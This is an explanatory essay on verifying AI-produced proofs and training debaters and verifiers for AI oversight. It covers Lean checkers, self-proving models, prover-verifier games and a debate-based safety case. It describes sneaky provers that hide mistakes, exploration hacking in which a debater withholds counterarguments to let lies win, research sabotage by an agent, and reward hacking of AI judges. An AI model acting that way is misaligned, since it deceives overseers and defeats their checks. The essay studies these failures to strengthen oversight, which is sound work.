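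De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that everything con-leche accepts is consistent if standard set theory is. So Claude wrote both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and one of the programs that approved it. This would be a serious conflict of interest if anyone had to trust Claude, but Lean's official checker has verified the proof about con-leche, and nanoda, which other people developed, also accepts the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could still have bugs. To reduce this risk, Breitner produced a second version in another programming language, so a false proof would probably need a matching bug in both to get through.

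With the checkers, mathematicians didn't need to understand the proof before accepting it. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft, written with three AI systems, that explains the argument for the zeta function. It still relied on thirteen statements that the draft doesn't prove. If a proof has no Lean code, mathematicians have to read it to find its mistakes. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena reports that OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code.

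### Success without a known bound

The checkers would have rejected a false proof however Claude had found it, so soundness is as strong as in universal search. Completeness is weaker, because brute force is certain to find a proof of any provable theorem, but nobody could have guaranteed that Claude would find this one or said how long it would take. The bound for Levin tree search doesn't help, because calculating it requires the probability that the policy assigns to the solution, and nobody knows the solution in advance.

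Past results were a poor guide. In August Anthropic had asked Claude to work on the same problem, and reported that Claude couldn't settle the hypothesis but found a smaller result along the way. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035, although some of those forecasts were probably out of date. Mowshowitz also describes a test in which Claude estimated a 0.05% chance that an effort like Alpöge's would succeed within 40 days, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

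A developer can keep the old guarantee by reserving half of the computation for brute force, as in Schmidhuber's system, or by giving every move some minimum probability. Neither slows the search much, but the guarantee is still of no practical use, since finding even the shorter proof could take up to 2^760,000 attempts. Whether the search succeeds in practice depends on what the model has learned, and developers can only find out by trying it.

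A failed search is very weak evidence that no proof exists. It may lead developers to reject a safe program, but it cannot lead them to accept an unsafe one. Developers lose this protection when training has to rely on human judgment instead of an exact checker.

Estimates of what AI will prove next can also change quickly. Mowshowitz reports that the odds on a real-money prediction market that someone would settle whether P equals NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but considers the jump an overreaction.

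## Whether training finds the honest strategy

Someone who knows the combination of the 100-digit lock can open it in seconds. A learner that earns a reward only when the lock opens will almost certainly never earn one, because it would have to try something like 10^100 combinations first. Training an honest debater can run into the same problem. A theorem may guarantee that there is an honest strategy a debater could carry out with little computation, but developers rely on training to produce their debaters, and it may never find that strategy.

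A debate theorem can at best show that the honest strategy exists and takes a feasible amount of computation. For training to find that strategy, the model also has to try it occasionally, because training can't reward something the model never does. This is the exploration problem. Even if the model does try it, optimisation may settle on a different strategy that gets about as much reward. Few theorems cover exploration or optimisation for neural networks, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

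### Models that prove their own answers

Training is easiest to analyse when the verifier is a fixed program. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, consider a model that answers a question x with y and then has to convince a verifier V in an interactive proof. People write V by hand and prove that it is sound. The *verifiability* of a model P is the probability that it succeeds:

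$$\text{ver}(P) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim P(x)}\big[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P\big],$$

where μ is the distribution of questions. A model is β-*self-proving* if its verifiability is at least β.

Soundness holds for every question because it depends only on V, which has at most a small probability s of accepting a wrong answer from any prover. Training changes the model but not V, so bad training can't weaken this guarantee. Completeness depends on the honest prover, which the trained model only imitates. Training can make the model succeed on most questions from μ, but it may still fail on any particular one.

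Amit and colleagues tested this on greatest common divisors. For 1071 and 462 the answer is 21, and the proof is the pair −3 and 7, because

$$-3 \times 1071 + 7 \times 462 = 21.$$

The verifier checks this equation and that 21 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 1071 and 462 also divides the left-hand side, so none can be larger than 21. No wrong answer has such a proof, so s is zero.

There are two ways to train the model. In *transcript learning*, it imitates conversations that ended with V accepting. Somebody has to supply these conversations, which is feasible if the protocol is doubly efficient. Otherwise, developers can sometimes choose a solution first and then construct a problem that it solves. For example, factoring p − 1 for a given large prime p is generally hard, but it is easy to choose the factors first and test whether their product plus one is prime. Amit and colleagues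 warn that a model trained on such examples may learn quirks of how the examples were made.

In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that V accepts. This method needs no transcripts, but the model learns nothing until V accepts an attempt. Amit and colleagues therefore first use transcripts to train a model that sometimes succeeds, then improve it with reinforcement learning.

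They used a small transformer with 6.3 million weights and numbers up to 10,000, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The reinforcement learning started from a model that could prove fewer than half of its answers and took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning. The intermediate steps in the last row come from Euclid's algorithm, and they help for the same reason that complete chains of thought make learning easier. The models also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the training examples showed.

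Out of 10,000 answers from the best model, about 9,600 would come with a valid proof. The verifier would reject the other 400, of which about 260 would be right and 140 wrong. A user who relies on the verifier would therefore lose some correct answers but never accept a wrong one.

Euclid's algorithm is fast, so a feasible honest strategy existed here. The transcripts demonstrated it, and the model didn't have to find it by exploration. Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning converges if the probability of reproducing an accepted transcript is a concave function of the weights, because such a function has no inferior peaks where training could get stuck. The number of examples in the theorem grows with the square of the number of tokens the prover sends. Neural networks generally don't satisfy the concavity condition, and the paper has no convergence theorem for reinforcement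 learning. Reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards has nevertheless become a common way to train language models.

### When the verifier learns too

Nobody can write a program that checks every argument in plain English, so in *prover-verifier training* the verifier is a neural network that learns alongside the prover. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems.

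One prover was trained for two roles. It earns rewards in the helpful role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, a smaller model, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it. Each round starts by training the verifier to tell correct from incorrect solutions by provers from earlier rounds. The prover then trains against the new verifier.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. No people took part in the training, but it taught the model to explain itself clearly, and people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions. It also taught the model to hide mistakes, and they became worse at judging the sneaky solutions.

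The helpful prover gave clear explanations but solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. This kept the accuracy and made the solutions look clearer, but the improvement in clarity has only been assessed qualitatively so far and still needs testing with people.

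In the theory behind the game, a complete and sound verifier exists exactly when the game has a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. The verifier has to lead because it must withstand the best attack on whatever rule it adopts. The proof allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions, but Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of finding the equilibrium efficiently with neural networks. They also used problems with known answers, so a program could determine which solutions were correct, whereas in oversight that information is usually missing.

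### Learning to play with 2^1000 possible replies

Debate is also difficult to learn because it has an enormous number of possible moves. If a reply is 1,000 bits long, there are N = 2^1000 possible replies, and standard algorithms for learning to play games need to consider each of them in every round. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of this work a player can avoid.

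The measure of success is *regret*, which is how much more reward the best single reply would have earned over T rounds than the player actually earned. In a zero-sum game such as debate, if both players have low average regret, their average play is close to an equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues assume an oracle that looks at the opponent's past moves j₁, …, j_t and returns

$$\arg\max_{i} \; \Big\{\sum_{s=1}^{t} A(i, j_s) + r_i\Big\},$$

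where A(i, j) is the reward for playing i against j and r_i is random noise. In words, the oracle finds the reply that would have done best so far, after slightly changing every reply's score at random. With one call per round, the expected regret is

$$O\big(\sqrt{T \ln N}\big).$$

For N = 2^1000 and a hidden constant of 1, about seven million rounds bring the average regret down to 0.01.

The noise is needed because a player who always plays the exact best response to past rounds is predictable. In a game where one player wins if two coins match, an opponent who works out the rule can win every time. Without noise, the regret of any efficient algorithm can be of order √N, so the average regret may stay high for about 10^150 rounds.

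This theorem makes the number of rounds feasible by leaving the brute-force search to the oracle. Chen and colleagues count each oracle call as one step, but a call has to find the best of 2^1000 replies, which makes the oracle much like Christiano's magic box. A trained language model can often find a good reply, but nobody can guarantee that it finds the best one. The theorem also concerns equilibria in general, so it helps with honesty only if the rules of the debate make honest play an equilibrium.

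They also ran debates about 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. Adding noise to the judge's scores and making the debaters' replies more random led to more correct verdicts, with a one-sided p-value of 0.045. This is weak evidence about learning, because they tried three kinds of noise and didn't train any of the models.

### Strategies a model avoids trying

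So far, exploration has been a matter of luck and computation. A capable model might also avoid a strategy on purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examine what this would do to an argument for safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research in an isolated data centre at an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. The developer has to defend four claims:

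- Debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with any other policy.
- In every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the company uses the agent.
- An agent with this error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

To support the claim about training, the developer first needs a proof that efficient models can play the equilibrium. Rewards that level off are evidence that training has converged, but it may have converged only to a local equilibrium, where small changes in strategy don't help either debater but a large one would. To rule this out, the developer needs an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the models aren't missing high rewards from strategies they haven't tried.

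*Exploration hacking* would make evidence of convergence misleading. Suppose Bob knows a counterargument that exposes a certain kind of lie but uses it only once in a billion debates. It then has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million training debates. Alice's lies keep winning, the rewards level off, and training looks finished. The theorem about global equilibria is still true, but these debaters haven't reached one. Both may be copies of the same model, so Bob may have the same reason as Alice to keep the counterargument from people.

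The rest of the safety case then fails too. If the agent takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, it makes about ten errors, which is safe if effective sabotage takes 50 bad actions. But if training stopped at a local equilibrium where the real rate is 1%, the agent can take about 100 bad actions, which is enough for sabotage. The plan also requires a checker model to debate the agent's research paper several times, and the paper must pass every time before anyone uses it. Buhl and colleagues require an exploration guarantee for this checker as well. If its critic avoids the decisive counterargument, repeating the debate won't help. Retraining during use has the same weakness.

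Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get robust exploration guarantees, and they call this a major gap. One idea is to let a trusted model make many attempts at each debate and see whether the best one beats the trained model. With 1,000 attempts, this would probably find a strategy that the trusted model uses once in 300 tries, but would almost certainly miss one used once in a billion. Another idea is to freeze Alice, train Bob further, and see whether Alice's reward falls. A sharp fall would mean the original training had missed something, but the absence of a fall is reassuring only if Bob isn't still holding back. They also suggest looking inside the network for unexplored strategies, and expect new methods of this kind to be necessary.

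The equilibrium may be too hard for training to find even if the model doesn't deliberately avoid it. Buhl and colleagues note, as weak evidence that finding it is feasible, that algorithms can solve Stackelberg games in polynomial time if the game is written out as a table. They acknowledge that their game isn't of this kind, and for debate the table would have at least 2^1000 rows. UK AISI's alignment team adds in its research agenda that learning theory can show convergence to a near-optimum only if everything is convex, which neural networks are not.

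In prover-estimator debate, the proof's method for constructing the estimator is computationally infeasible. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, states that an exponential-time algorithm is probably unavoidable in general. The listed problems include finding natural assumptions that would allow a polynomial-time algorithm and designing a debate protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking.

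The approach still has an advantage over trying to detect bad intentions directly. Nobody has a precise definition of "scheming", but whether a model could earn much more reward by playing differently is a fairly well-defined question. It's useful to answer only if the reward is right, since better exploration of a bad reward can make the model worse.

### Dominant strategies and moving targets

Some equilibria should be easier for training to find than others. In rock-paper-scissors, the best move depends on what the opponent is doing, so two players who keep adjusting to each other can cycle through the moves without settling. If a player has a dominant strategy, it remains the best way to play whatever the opponent does.

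Prover-estimator debate relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice should choose her strategy according to how Bob will eventually respond. But ordinary training rewards her for beating Bob as he is now, and Bob may need a new strategy whenever she changes hers. Li and colleagues write that training for dominant-strategy equilibria, like the one in their sampling protocol, is "much more stable and tractable" in practice, but they report no training experiment.

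Their argument is plausible. The protocol is also practical in another way, because for simple rules such as a majority vote, developers can program Bob's sampling strategy directly and train only Alice. However, a dominant strategy can still have a weak training signal. With ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest Alice wins every debate, while a lying one may win up to 1,023 out of 1,024, so their average rewards may differ by only 0.1%. Basing each reward on thousands of debates would strengthen the signal, but it would take thousands of times more computation. Alice also has to discover stable arguments, and dominance doesn't help with that.

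Guan and Hou tested the Stackelberg version with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on questions about long texts. The estimator trained every iteration to give accurate probabilities, using labels from stronger models. The prover trained every fifth iteration to exploit the estimator's mistakes. In the main experiment, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward stayed mostly negative. By the end, the prover had hardly changed from the original model.

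Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't match what gradient-based training can learn, and that small model size doesn't fully explain the failure. This is a stronger conclusion than their data supports. A main run of up to 100 iterations allows only about 20 updates to the prover, and the 8-billion-weight model took four days for 120 iterations. The sub-claims in the sample transcript have little connection to the main claim, so the prover was probably not making the kind of argument the theorem is about. The failure looks mostly like one of exploration. It shows that good incentives don't teach a weak model to debate, but it is little evidence about a model that already can. No published experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of equilibrium directly.

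### Trained debaters and proof graders

Other experiments with trained debaters have had better results, usually with simpler protocols than those in the theorems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews several. In 2024, training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. In 2026, reinforcement learning with a weaker AI judge improved debaters' mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

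*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge scores answers without hearing an opponent. Both methods give models a reason to find answers that merely look good to the judge. Debate reduced this reward hacking, which the 2026 review describes as the first evidence of its kind. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also supports using debate to produce the training signal. These results are encouraging, but a reduction in reward hacking is much weaker than the theorems' guarantee that a model gains nothing by lying.

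The review found that people corrected their judgments after hearing a debate, but weaker AI models did not. Developers use AI judges because people are too slow and expensive to judge millions of debates. If these judges respond differently from people, experiments with them may underestimate how well debate works, and training with them may reward debaters for the wrong behavior.

Many earlier successes also depended on the debaters having access to a text that the judge couldn't see, which made quoting the right passage a strong move. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the benefit had not carried over to debates where the judge had nearly the same information but was less capable, which is closer to the situation in AI oversight.

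Training critics has worked on a large scale in mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a language model that writes proofs in mathematical prose and another that grades them by looking for mistakes. The grader could easily earn rewards by inventing mistakes, so a further check, meta-verification, tests whether the mistakes it reports are real. Training alternates between the grader and the proof writer. As the proofs become harder to grade, the system spends more computation on checking them and uses the results as new training labels, without human help. Li and colleagues point out that this resembles a debate, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism.

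The resulting model does well on competition mathematics, so training can find good strategies for this kind of game. But unlike Lean, the grader can accept a false proof. Running it many times removes random mistakes, but not the ones it makes every time.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how oversight changes as the gap in capability grows. They treat it as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and give both Elo ratings as in chess, where a player 400 points behind can expect to score about one point in 11 games. They also consider chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then helps to check the next. The estimated success rates at a gap of 400 points were:

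| Game | Successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game of hidden roles) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

In the last three games, the overseer does little better than the gap alone would suggest. Debate helps the weaker side much more, but it still fails almost half the time, which is far too often to rely on. Success rates fall further for stronger systems. These rates come from curves fitted to particular models and games, so better protocols or training could change them.

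### What a learned judge can guarantee

Self-proving models keep their soundness because the verifier V is a fixed program that has been proven sound. A learned judge has no such proof, and high accuracy on test examples is a poor substitute. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one in a billion false arguments. There are about 10^301 possible arguments of 1,000 bits, so if nearly all of them are false, the judge still accepts about 10^292 false ones. A prover that tries random arguments finds one after about a billion attempts, which takes 12 days at 1,000 attempts a second. Reinforcement learning against a frozen judge searches for them far more efficiently.

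*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) therefore proposes a stronger target for a learned verifier h:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\exists \text{ a false argument } \tau \text{ about } x \text{ that } h \text{ accepts}\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

On all but a small fraction ε of problems from the distribution D, such a verifier accepts no false argument, however hard the prover searches. In return, it may reject some correct arguments. The exceptions, where a false argument might succeed, are tolerable if D describes the problems that people really ask about. But if the prover can influence which problems come up, it can look for these exceptions.

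Prover-verifier training offers weaker guarantees. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the same family of models, and measure it with a limited set of attacks. A verifier that withstands those attacks may fail against a stronger model or a longer search. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which also uses trained verifiers, notes that methods with access to a model's weights can provide stronger guarantees but don't yet work for the larger problems and models it studies.

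When the learned judge replaces a person, it also has to predict that person's judgments, including on arguments designed to mislead. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training. Systematic errors are more dangerous because debaters earn more reward by exploiting them, so training reinforces the exploitation. A panel of judges can help if their errors differ. If the same false argument convinces all of them, training will lead the debaters towards it, and better exploration will help them find it sooner.
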